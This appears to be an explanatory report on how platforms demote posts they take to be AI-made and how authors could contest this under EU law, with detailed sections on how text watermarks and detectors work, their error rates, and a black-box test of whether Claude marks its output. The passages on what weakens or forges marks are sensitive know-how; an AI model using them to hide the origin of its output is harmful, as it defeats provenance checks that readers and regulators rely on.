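# Contesting automated demotion based on machine-readable signs of AI origin

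## What is a provenance signal, and what would it take to contest one?

Provenance signals are machine-readable indications of how content was made, such as a signed note inside an image file, a statistical pattern in a text's wording, a score from detection software, or a box the author ticked. Online platforms can read these signals automatically and use them to decide whether to label a post, remove it, or leave it up but show it to fewer people. Showing a post to fewer people is called demotion, and a demotion that the platform hides from the author is commonly known as a shadowban. Authors who think a demotion is mistaken may want to contest it, meaning they get someone with the power to change the decision to review it. Whether they can do so depends partly on the technology and partly on the law, chiefly European Union law.

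Suppose a woman writes a 1,200-word essay about the planned closure of her local hospital. The argument and nearly all the sentences are hers. She asks an AI model to correct the spelling and grammar, then pastes the corrected version into the platform where she usually writes. Her essays there tend to get two or three thousand readers, but this one gets forty. The platform sends her no message, the essay is still on her page, and friends can open it when she sends them the link. She cannot tell whether software on the platform found a sign of AI in the text and a rule cut its reach, or whether people are tired of reading about the hospital.

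### The four kinds of signal

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of technique. Some record information about the origin of content when someone makes or edits it, while others examine finished content and classify it as synthetic or not. The two overlap, since a hidden watermark is useful only to someone with a detector for it.

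Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how it changed, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. The most important standard here is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The software that makes or edits the file writes and signs the record. Anyone with a compatible reader can open it, unless a screenshot or format conversion has stripped it out. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the record in a PDF can even show that an AI tool wrote paragraphs three to five of a given section. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for AI companies and publishers, acknowledges that text pasted into a posting box cannot carry such a record.

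For pasted text, the recorded signal is the text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers do not notice. The AI company adds it as the model generates the text. Only people with the company's key or permission to use its detector can read it.

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates from style alone whether a machine wrote a text. It doesn't look for a mark, so it needs no such key. A detection company or the platform itself produces the score after the text is written, without help from any AI company. Whoever runs the detector sees the score, and the author sees it only if the operator shares it. The Code's drafters judged detection without marks too immature to meet the quality requirements of EU law and left it optional for AI companies.

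The author's own declaration is the simplest of the four. The author usually ticks a box or chooses a label. Advertisers, for example, can use the AI-label setting that Google added to five of its advertising products in July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The platform reads the declaration directly, and readers can see it too if the platform turns it into a visible label. The signal depends on the author's honesty, which can count against her. If the essayist ticks "made with AI" because a model fixed her commas, the platform receives the same signal as it does from someone who posted a chatbot's answer without reading it.

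Two EU laws are relevant to these signals. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. This duty, in Article 50, has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Since 2 December it has also applied to systems that were already on the market, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The European Commission counted some 190 signatories to the accompanying Code by the end of July. The Digital Services Act, or DSA (Regulation 2022/2065), governs how platforms treat content that users post and what they must tell those users. A platform that only carries other people's AI content is not a "deployer" with labelling duties under Article 50, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations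 for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve the marks and help people detect AI content, but their DSA duties are unchanged. It also expects the marks to help the largest platforms meet their separate DSA duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, according to PPC Land. The AI Act therefore makes these signals more common, and platforms have reasons to read them, but an author must rely mainly on the DSA for rights against a platform that misreads one.

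### From a signal to a lost audience

The platform's software first reads the signal by opening the metadata, sending the text to a watermark detector or running a classifier. C2PA includes platform operators among the intended readers of its credentials and expects that they may base policy decisions on the credentials. The Code encourages AI companies to make their detectors available inside platforms.

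The software then converts what it found into a score or a category. Content Credentials supply categories. One is for works that a model created entirely, another is for works to which someone applied AI "augmentation, correction or enhancement", and another is for composites with at least one AI element. A style-based detector produces a score, and the platform has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, an essay that scores 0.83 becomes "AI" and one that scores 0.79 does not, though their scores are nearly the same. Once the platform has stored only "AI: yes", neither the ranking software nor an employee who later opens the record can see whether the model wrote the essay or only corrected its punctuation.

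A rule then attaches a consequence to the category. For example, posts in the "AI" category might lose a quarter of their ranking score, or the platform might show them only to people who already follow the author.

How many readers the penalty takes away depends on the recommendation feed, the stream of posts that a platform selects for each reader. In a typical design, ranking software gives every candidate post a score for every reader, often a prediction of how likely that person is to read, like or share it, and fills the feed with the highest-scoring posts. Suppose that a thousand posts compete for fifty places in one reader's feed, that the fiftieth scores 0.50, and that the hospital essay scores 0.60. The reader would normally see the essay, but a penalty of a quarter lowers its score to 0.45 and keeps it out of the feed. If the writer's other usual readers have similar feeds, she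 loses nearly her whole audience. Where the feed also learns from early reactions, the loss grows, because a post that few people see collects few reactions.

Authors can see when a platform labels or removes a post, because the label appears on the post and a removed post's link stops working. Demotion changes nothing on the author's page. Its only trace is a low view count, which a dull headline, a holiday weekend or a big news story can also cause. To recognise a demotion from her own statistics, the essayist would need to know how many people would have seen the essay without it, and only the platform can estimate that.

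### Three ways for the outcome to be wrong

The signal itself may be false. A style-based detector could have flagged the essayist even if she had used no AI. Signed metadata can also be false, though less obviously, because the signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was correct. C2PA lets a program describe a component as AI-generated when the component has no record of its own, and that description then rests on the signer's word.

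In the case as first told, the problem is different because the signal may be true but the platform may misinterpret it. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists proofreading among the ordinary uses that can leave a mark on a text whose ideas came from someone else. Correcting a few commas may not be enough for the mark to register. A platform that takes the mark to mean that Claude wrote the text, rather than processed it, draws a conclusion the mark does not support.

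A platform that treats every marked text as AI-generated is also applying a broader idea of AI content than the AI Act, the law that produced the marks. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of the standard editing that Article 50 exempts from marking, and Faegre Drinker reports that the final guidelines extended the exemption to AI translations. Yet Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that Claude's translations carry its watermark, since the model chooses every word. Marks can therefore appear on text for which EU law requires none. There is also no agreed vocabulary for degrees of AI involvement that a platform could use instead. The first draft of the Code would have had publishers sort their labelled content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final version dropped that common classification, as Freshfields'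 *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains, although the Commission's optional icons still separate generated content from modified content.

The platform may also get the facts right but apply a rule that does not cover them. If the essayist had let the model draft half the essay and disclosed this, her single essay would fall outside a published rule that demotes only mass-produced or undisclosed AI content. Article 50 similarly treats texts with the same origin differently. A publisher must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

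These errors call for different evidence, and an author who answers the wrong one will lose. Early drafts and a version history are good evidence against a false detector score. They do little against a watermark, because the drafts and the mark can both be genuine. The essayist instead needs the AI company's account of what its mark can and cannot show. If the rule itself is the problem, technical evidence does not help, and she has to argue from the rule's wording, which she can do only if the platform has published it.

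### What contesting a demotion requires

An author has to know that a demotion happened before she can contest it, and the essayist with her forty readers is stuck at this step.

She also has to know the ground for the demotion: which signal the platform relied on, what category it drew from the signal, and which rule it applied. A message that her post "may not meet our quality standards" would confirm her suspicion but give her nothing to answer. At least where the signal is a mark, the information exists, because the Code requires AI companies' detection tools to indicate, as far as is technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or some other technique. But the Code binds the companies that sign it as providers or publishers of AI content, and its detection rules do not require a platform that used such a tool to tell the author which technique the result came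 from.

She then needs proof, which is harder for writers to get than for people who make images. Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials with a free tool, but most people cannot test text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Because watermark results for plain text may mislead, the Code allows AI companies, for the time being, to reserve those detectors for verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Anthropic limits its detector to such experts and to some businesses that must check their own output. The restriction is a reasonable way to protect the public from unreliable results, but it means that a fact-checker could test the hospital essay while its author, who has the most at stake, could not.

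Access to a detection tool would give her useful evidence for an appeal, because the Code entitles users to download a signed result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text they submitted. But a clean result would show only that one company's detector found no mark, and Anthropic cautions that text without a detectable mark may still be AI-generated. Companies that have signed the Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that nobody has to try each one in turn. Even then, finding no mark will not establish that a person wrote the text.

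Finally, she has to reach a reviewer who can change the outcome and repair the loss. A reviewer who can remove a label but not change the ranking cannot help her, nor can one who only runs the same detector again. Repairing the loss is harder than reversing the demotion, because much of a post's value depends on when people see it. If the council votes on the hospital on Thursday, a correction the following month restores the essay's ranking but comes too late for anyone to read it before the vote.

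## Which platforms reduce the reach of content they take to be AI-made?

Meta, LinkedIn and Snapchat have announced that they will show some AI content to fewer people. The penalty is similar on all three. The post stays up and the author's followers or contacts can still see it, but the platform largely stops recommending it to anyone else. The platforms differ in what triggers the penalty and in what a wrongly demoted author would have to show.

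| Platform | What costs a post its recommendations | Effect of declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | A realistic AI-made image, video or sound recording without a label | Restores eligibility |
| LinkedIn | Text that a classifier rates as generic and AI-like | None announced |
| Snapchat (Spotlight feed) | A video that AI generated entirely | None, since the rule turns on origin |

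Only LinkedIn's rule targets writing. If the essayist had posted her hospital essay there, the rule could explain her lost audience. On Facebook, Meta's rule could explain the loss only if she had illustrated the essay with a picture that Meta took for an unlabelled AI photograph.

### Meta penalises the missing label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling a wider range of AI images, video and audio in May 2024, after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its content decisions. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company applied a label when it detected an industry-standard AI indicator or the uploader disclosed using AI.

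Meta found that its original label, "Made with AI", was appearing on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators, according to *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted to Partnership on AI. The company changed the label to "AI info", which covers edited as well as generated work. In 2024 a photographer who had touched up a picture was given a misleading label. Under the rule that Meta announced on 2 December 2026, a similar error could also stop her picture from reaching anyone who does not already follow her.

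Meta's new rule covers realistic images, video and audio that someone made with AI and posted without a label. It applies if viewers could reasonably mistake the content for a real image, video or recording, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Still images are the main addition. An older Meta help page required labels for content such as a realistic video of people in a market or a song with AI vocals, and warned of possible penalties, but it exempted images altogether. The new rule still exempts clearly stylised work, such as cartoons, and content with only minor AI edits.

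Instagram and its Edits app now warn creators before publication if an uploaded file contains signals of AI use, as Sunnetci (2026) reported in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. If a creator posts without a label and Meta detects AI content that needs one, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator. The post can drop out of Instagram's Explore section, its Reels suggestions and the recommended posts in the main feed. Creators can regain eligibility by adding the label or by requesting a review "if they think we made a mistake", as Meta put it in a statement quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. Accounts that repeatedly leave AI content unlabelled can lose recommendations for the whole profile or Page. Neither EconoTimes nor Sunnetci reports how many violations that takes.

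A photographer in this position knows far more than the essayist, because Meta tells her about the demotion and the rule behind it. But Meta has not promised to send her the evidence for the penalty, so she may still not know whether it relied on metadata from her editing program, an invisible watermark or a classifier's estimate.

Meta maintains that the label itself does not reduce reach. A creator who used AI and forgot to disclose it can therefore fix the mistake easily by adding the label. A wrongly flagged creator is in an awkward position, because she can add the label herself but can't control a review. A photojournalist with a genuine picture of a warehouse fire may find that declaring it AI-made is the surest way to regain her audience while the story is still news. Her readers would then see a genuine photograph labeled as AI-made, and Meta would have no record of its error.

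Instagram has conceded that its systems "may not always get this right", which Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, took as a sign that wider enforcement could bring more false positives. Meta also says it cannot label every piece of AI content, and an unlabelled AI picture keeps its reach if Meta fails to detect it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubted that Meta would enforce the rule effectively, given how much unlabelled AI material already circulates on its platforms. She also cited Meta staff who had called the company's move to automated moderation a "mess", a description that Meta disputed. The rule is only days old, so there is no record yet of its errors and reviews.

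Meta had tried the same approach on whole profiles a few months earlier. Instagram began testing an optional "AI creator" label in the spring of 2026, while independent watchdogs were criticising voluntary disclosure as a safeguard against high-risk AI media, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*. On 31 August Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and introduced a penalty for accounts that feature an AI-generated person but lack the label. If Instagram detects such an account, it notifies the creator and may stop recommending the account. The creator can add the label or appeal through Account Status, the page in the app that shows account restrictions, and a successful appeal makes the account eligible for recommendation again, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Instagram tells AI-generated profiles to label up or lose reach*. People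 who use AI tools but appear as themselves do not need the label.

MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* compared the August rule with Instagram's assurance in May that the label would not affect distribution. The two are compatible, since Instagram still promises that labelled profiles keep their reach. But the disclosure was optional in May, and by the end of August it was a condition for reaching new people, so creators who earn money from their reach no longer had a choice in practice. Facebook adopted an equivalent for its Pages in December, with the tag "AI-generated Page".

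Neither rule targets text, so an author can post a chatbot's essay on Facebook without a label and break neither. The December rule can still affect writers through their illustrations, because Meta stops recommending the whole post. If the essayist had added a lifelike AI picture of an empty ward, Meta would presumably have stopped recommending her own words along with the picture.

### LinkedIn judges how a post reads

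In May 2026 LinkedIn announced a system against what it calls "AI slop", meaning posts that sound polished but have little substance. The company does not object to AI as a writing aid. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* quotes LinkedIn's executive editor, Laura Lorenzetti, describing the target as content that "appears to be generated by AI and lacks clear perspective". LinkedIn leaves such posts up but often shows them only to the author's direct contacts. This hurts a newcomer with eighty contacts, who has almost no other way to find readers, more than a consultant with 20,000, who may barely notice.

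Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes how the company built the system. Editors and content managers marked thousands of posts as generic or original, following detailed definitions of low and high quality. Several people usually reviewed each post for consistency. LinkedIn then trained machine-learning models on these examples to find the same patterns across the platform. The system also learns from how members engage with posts. The Next Web mentions one pattern LinkedIn singled out, the "it's not X, it's Y" construction.

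LinkedIn's editors were judging quality. Nothing in Entrepreneur's account suggests that anyone checked whether a person or a model had written the training examples, so the models have learned to recognise posts like the ones the editors found generic, and people wrote plenty of those before chatbots existed. In an appeal, the essayist could use her drafts and version history to prove that she wrote every sentence, but LinkedIn could still reply that the essay was generic. She would have to argue that it had something to say, which is a matter of taste, and the person judging it might be one of the editors whose judgments were used to train the classifier.

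LinkedIn reported that in early tests the system correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time. The Decoder and The Next Web noted that the company had published no data on false positives, so one cannot tell from that figure what share of demoted authors were treated unfairly.

LinkedIn judges comments by behaviour as well as wording. Someone who comments much faster and more often than a person normally would is probably using an automation tool, which LinkedIn's terms forbid. This is better evidence than style because it concerns what the account did, but it doesn't help with judging a single essay.

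On 30 July LinkedIn added a button that lets readers mark a post as "Seems like AI slop". Hari Srinivasan, the chief product officer, said that slop is hard to define and that the reports would help the company tune its models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. Readers' guesses about AI therefore feed into the system that decides how widely later posts are shown. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *LinkedIn’s Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now*, Srinivasan also promised better classifiers to reduce slop in suggested posts and posts from outside a member's network.

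Clicking the button changes what that member sees, but it reduces the post's overall reach only if many members raise the same concern, Social Media Today reported. Srinivasan added that the company weighs many signals together and has safeguards against members who use the button to target someone unfairly.

*Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and that views of posts LinkedIn classified as slop fell by 40% compared with a few weeks earlier. TechSpot noted that the 40% covers only posts LinkedIn had already classified this way, so it does not show that members are publishing less AI content. The figure is more useful as evidence of demotion, because it is the company's own estimate of how its measures affected those posts, and platforms rarely publish such estimates.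 It is an overall figure, so an individual author may have lost much more or nothing at all.

If enough members flag a LinkedIn post as seeming AI-generated, its author receives a private notification in Post Analytics, the page with the post's statistics, according to TweakTown's *Over a million LinkedIn posts have been flagged as AI slop*. LinkedIn describes the message as feedback, not an accusation of spam. The notification depends on reader flags, but the classifier can act without them, so an author might get the message when her reach is unharmed, or have her post confined to her contacts when no reader has complained. TechSpot, The Next Web and Entrepreneur describe no notice of the classifier's decision and no way to appeal against it. Whether the DSA requires either is a separate question.

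Until the end of July, LinkedIn itself offered members an "enhance your post" tool that edited their text with AI, so a member could accept LinkedIn's suggested wording and then have its classifier mark the result as generic. The company has since replaced the tool with one that proofreads without changing the writer's voice. Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, classified 41% of the long LinkedIn posts it examined as fully AI-generated. The figure comes from the company's own detector, but it gives an idea of how many authors a system like LinkedIn's could affect.

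### Snapchat penalises AI origin itself

Snap announced in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (31 July 2026) that wholly AI-generated videos were no longer eligible for recommendation on Spotlight, Snapchat's public video feed. Users may still upload them, but Snapchat will show them only to people who already follow the creator, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*.

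A creator who labels a lifelike AI film can keep her reach on Instagram, but on Snapchat's Spotlight she loses recommendations even if the film is labeled and well made. Snap presented the rule as a response to low-quality, repetitive AI content, but AI origin triggers the penalty, so the rule affects a careful animator as well as someone who posts forty near-identical clips a day. It is the clearest case of a platform demoting content for its AI origin alone.

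The rule exempts videos that creators edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools, though Snapchat attaches transparency indicators to them. A creator who films her own street and has an AI tool replace the sky, the traffic and the passers-by has made something between an edited video and a generated one. Since she would not deny using AI, the definition of a wholly generated video would matter more to her than any technical test. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report on the rule does not explain how Snap identifies such videos or what someone can do if Snap gets it wrong.

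### Labels, reader scans and removals

Other platforms have measures against AI content that are easy to mistake for demotion. Nikolai Savic, who has five million TikTok followers, told the Wall Street Journal that the platform had labelled some of his cooking videos as AI-generated, although he had painstakingly edited them himself. Entrepreneur retold the case as an example of the spotty record of automated labels, which also miss some AI work. Savic complained about the label, and the story does not establish that TikTok showed the videos to fewer people. A false label could still reduce his reach indirectly, if viewers who believe it scroll past and the feed adjusts to their reactions.

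Substack, a platform for newsletters and essays, has let readers scan posts, notes, comments and replies for AI text since 21 July 2026. The scan works on anything of more than 100 words published on or after that date, and uses Pangram's detector to estimate the split between human and AI text. PYMNTS describes this as a tool for readers and doesn't mention any effect on Substack's recommendations. A wrong score would harm the author by lowering a reader's opinion of her, and she might never find out about the scan. She would also have no decision by Substack to contest.

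Spotify has gone further than demotion. It reported in July that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs over twelve months. Rogelberg mentions the figure in an article about AI slop because AI makes it easy to produce songs in bulk. As she reports it, though, Spotify removed the tracks for being mass uploads or copies rather than for being AI-made, and the same policy would apply to a musician who uploaded the same recording many times by hand.

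The Next Web also describes YouTube as part of the wider crackdown on AI slop. A campaign against repetitive, low-effort videos could involve a ranking penalty, a rule about which channels can earn advertising money, or some other measure, so that description alone does not show that YouTube lowers a video's ranking when it finds a sign of AI.

### Which signals have a confirmed role in ranking

Meta has the best-documented use of a provenance signal in ranking. Since 2024, Instagram has relied on creators' declarations and on technical signals inside media files, as Sunnetci reports. Since December 2026, Instagram can stop recommending an image it detects as AI-made if the creator hasn't declared it. Declaring an image protects its creator from this loss of reach, and not declaring it hurts her only if another signal indicates AI origin.

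It is less clear whether Meta also penalises unmarked content because a classifier judges the picture to be AI-made. The pre-publication notices depend on signals in the file, but for posts that are already public, the company's announcement refers only to content that "we detect". Neither Marketing-Interactive nor MediaPost explains how Instagram concludes, under the August rule, that the person on a profile does not exist. If a classifier is involved, a flagged creator cannot inspect its guess as she can her file's metadata.

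A growing amount of content carries marks that Meta can read. Images from Muse Image, Meta's image generator launched in July 2026, carry an invisible watermark called Content Seal, which Meta designed to survive cropping, resizing and screenshots. Meta announced its December rule on the day the AI Act's marking duty reached older AI systems. Whether or not Meta intended this, the penalty now falls most reliably on people whose tools mark their output, while people who use obscure programs that leave no mark are more likely to escape it.

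For writing, the only confirmed signal among these platforms is LinkedIn's analysis of style. The Next Web reports that LinkedIn relies on stylistic and behavioural patterns, not watermarks. No announcement from Meta, LinkedIn or Snap in this coverage mentions a text watermark as a reason for demotion, and pasted text carries no file signals for Instagram to detect. The suspicion that a platform demotes essays for watermarks in their wording is reasonable, because the Code of Practice encourages the use of detectors inside platforms, but it is unconfirmed for now. If the essayist posted her text on LinkedIn and lost its audience there, the more likely cause is that a classifier rated her prose as generic, possibly because the AI model that corrected her grammar also smoothed out the phrases that made the essay sound like her.

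## What does a machine-readable mark prove about who wrote a text?

No platform has confirmed that it demotes writing because of a watermark, but a watermark would be better evidence of AI use than LinkedIn's judgment of how a post reads. A detector with the right key can show, with a small risk of error, that one company's model chose some of the words in a text, but not who had the ideas, who wrote the other words, or whether the model drafted the text or only translated it. A platform can therefore wrongly demote an author even when the watermark is genuine.

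### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the "green list", the easiest scheme to follow. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Before each draw, a program feeds the previous token into a secret function, which randomly splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The program then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Each new token produces a new split.

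With the bonus used in the main test, the model picks a green adjective over an otherwise equally likely red one about 88% of the time. When one word is nearly certain, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus changes almost nothing.

The detector does not need the model. It repeats the split for every token in a text and counts the green ones. A person who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about half the time, as a coin lands on heads. If G is the number of green tokens among T tokens in all, the detector computes

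z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T/2 is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and √(T/4) is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number.

A 200-token passage, or roughly 150 words, would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. With the threshold set at z = 4, the detector flags a passage that has at least 129. An unmarked text reaches that count by chance about 3 times in 100,000, so a platform that checked 10 million human-written posts of this length would wrongly flag about 300. The operator controls this number by setting the threshold. Researchers often compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 wrong flags from the same posts.

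The calculation assumes that each word a human writes has an independent chance of being green, which isn't quite true. If a pair of words such as "Barack Obama" comes out green once, it comes out green every time the writer uses it. An essay that repeats the name of one hospital thirty times could pick up thirty green tokens from a single random split. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed counting each repeated phrase only once, which solves most of the problem if the operator does it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-score is only an approximation, and that real false positive rates are higher than it predicts.

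Marked text is easy to recognise under this scheme. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a model write 200-token passages from news prompts, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them crossed the threshold. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

### When a person wrote most of the words

The test can reject only the hypothesis that someone produced the text without knowledge of the lists. A text that a person and a model wrote together is enough to reject that hypothesis.

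Suppose a model writes 80 tokens of a 200-token passage, 90% of them green, and a person writes the other 120. The model's tokens include 72 green ones, and the person's include about 60 by chance. The expected total of 132 is over the threshold, so the detector flags a text that is 60% human. The 90% figure is somewhat high, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured 80%. At that rate the expected total falls to 124 and a typical passage is not flagged, though I estimate that ordinary variation would still put about one in four over the threshold.

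The expected score depends on the text's length as well as the model's share of it. If the model supplies a share s of a text's T tokens, and a share q of the model's tokens are green, the expected score is z = 2s(q − ½)√T. The table assumes that 80% of the model's tokens and half of the person's are green.

| Text | Tokens | Share from the model | Expected green tokens | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
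| Short reply | 64 | 100% | 51 | 4.8 |
| Passage | 200 | 40% | 124 | 3.4 |
| Passage | 200 | 100% | 160 | 8.5 |
| Essay | 1,600 | 3% | 814 | 0.7 |
| Essay | 1,600 | 20% | 896 | 4.8 |
| Essay | 1,600 | 40% | 992 | 9.6 |

A score of 4.8 can come from a short reply that the model wrote alone or from a long essay in which it wrote a fifth of the text. The score measures how sure the detector can be that the model was involved, so a platform that treats it as the proportion of AI text is misreading it. Scoring each paragraph separately would estimate the proportion better, but short passages provide less evidence.

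The 1,200-word hospital essay has about 1,600 tokens. If the model only corrected her spelling, changing 3% of the tokens, the expected score is far below the threshold, and probably lower than the table's figure, since a spelling correction leaves hardly any choice of tokens. If the model went beyond its instructions and rewrote about 200 words, a sixth of the essay, she might not notice, but the expected score would reach 4.

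Revising a marked text by hand doesn't quickly remove the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if an editor who knew the lists changed 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way, the text would still score about 6.3. Their example uses a stricter version of the scheme, which forbids red tokens altogether. The mark will probably remain when an author rewrites a fifth of an AI draft, or when a critic quotes several hundred words of a chatbot's answer in order to attack it.

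### The watermark in Gemini and Claude

The best-known deployed watermarking scheme, SynthID-Text, does not use green lists. Google has used it to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot, and Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Anthropic uses a version of the same method for Claude.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. In the simplest illustration, the model draws eight candidates according to its normal probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. The program uses a secret key and the preceding four tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then pairs the candidates at random and advances the higher scorer in each pair, breaking ties at random.

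Suppose the sentence so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the eight draws are "grey" five times, "overcast" twice and "wet" once. If "overcast" and "wet" score 1 in the first round and "grey" scores 0, "grey" can survive that round only when it is paired with another "grey". After three rounds one token is left, and the model writes it. Dathathri and colleagues generally used thirty rounds in their experiments.

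The detector recomputes the scores for the words that appear in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text scores higher. As with green lists, the evidence is stronger in longer texts and weaker when the model has few plausible words to choose from.

The version of the method that Google deployed does not favour any word on average across possible keys. It may favour "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another, but each word appears about as often as it would without a watermark. Google compared some 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Changing the text so little makes the mark harder to detect.

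In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two publicly available models and set the detection threshold to give 1% false positives. The detector caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On computer code it did barely better than chance. They used a simple averaging detector, and a trained one might do better. Even so, a detector that misses six in ten 200-token passages written entirely by a model will miss more of those that a person mostly wrote.

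An author's chance of being falsely accused therefore depends on a threshold she does not know. No company has published how it calibrates its deployed detector, according to Nemecek and colleagues, and there are few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Google's released detector can at least return "uncertain" instead of watermarked or unwatermarked. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on a watermark that works across different language models, recommends treating a positive result "as evidence rather than proof", because a false claim can harm the person it concerns.

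By the same figures, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose a 200-token post is equally likely to have come from a marked model or a person. The detector finds no mark in 61% of the marked model's posts and 99% of the human ones, so a clean result lowers the probability of AI origin only from 50% to 38%. The evidence is even weaker if the post might also have come from a model with no watermark or one with a different key.

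Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a given model marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do so for Claude using only prompts and responses. In the basic test, Claude completed a sentence containing a number by choosing one of four fruits. Under a watermark like SynthID-Text, the number should shift the choice in the same direction whatever words come before it. A published version of this test found no sign of a mark in any of ten initial set-ups, although Anthropic says the model tested is watermarked.

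A redesigned test did better. The share of Claude Fable 5.1's answers naming the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the prompts, unevenly across digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 points to 47, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no shift.

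Sonnet's change is the most persuasive evidence that the test had picked up a watermark, while Haiku's unexplained null result is evidence against this. The test took thousands of responses per model, and the method does not show whether a particular essay carries a mark. To find out, an author depends on the company that holds the key.

### What a Claude mark can and cannot show

Anthropic applies its watermark in the model itself, so the text carries it whether the user works in the Claude app, in a programming tool or through a cloud partner such as Amazon. It also applies the watermark worldwide, because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. A columnist in Brazil who uses Claude to write for Brazilian readers therefore gets marked text because of a European law. By December 2026 the marked models went back as far as Claude Opus 3, although on six older models the mark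 may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words.

Anthropic says a mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" even as a sign that Claude processed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes the problem as "AI-assisted can look AI-generated".

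The more words Claude chose, the more likely a detector is to find the mark, so proofreading often leaves too little to detect, while a translation carries the mark throughout. The mark is also weaker in factual passages, which leave less room for choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the next word can only be "Mathematica". A list of dates and statutes that Claude compiled alone may therefore carry a weaker mark than a memoir that it translated, even though a person wrote the memoir.

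Anthropic also says that text from Claude may show no mark because the passage is too short, an older model produced it before marking began, or someone paraphrased it or mixed it into other writing. People can also forge marks, so a positive result does not guarantee that Claude was involved.

These marks do not identify a person. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The European Commission's guidelines say that marking in general concerns how content came about and "not who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could in principle give each customer a separate key and trace a text that way, and that no outside test could rule this out. They do not suggest that Anthropic does so, but outsiders cannot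 verify its assurance without an audit of the keys.

### Marks where the law requires none

The AI Act requires AI companies to mark generated text, with exceptions for editing. The Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, for example through small changes to grammar and readability. This exception does not apply if the changes materially affect the text's meaning, style or intent. Another exception, assessed case by case, covers AI systems that do not substantially alter the user's input. If a tool can both write and correct text, as a chatbot can, the company does not have to mark text the tool only corrected.

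The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and they have already changed once on what needs a mark. Under the earlier draft, as the law firm Covington described it, AI translations and black-and-white pictures that AI had coloured needed marking. The final version exempts both, but summaries still need a mark.

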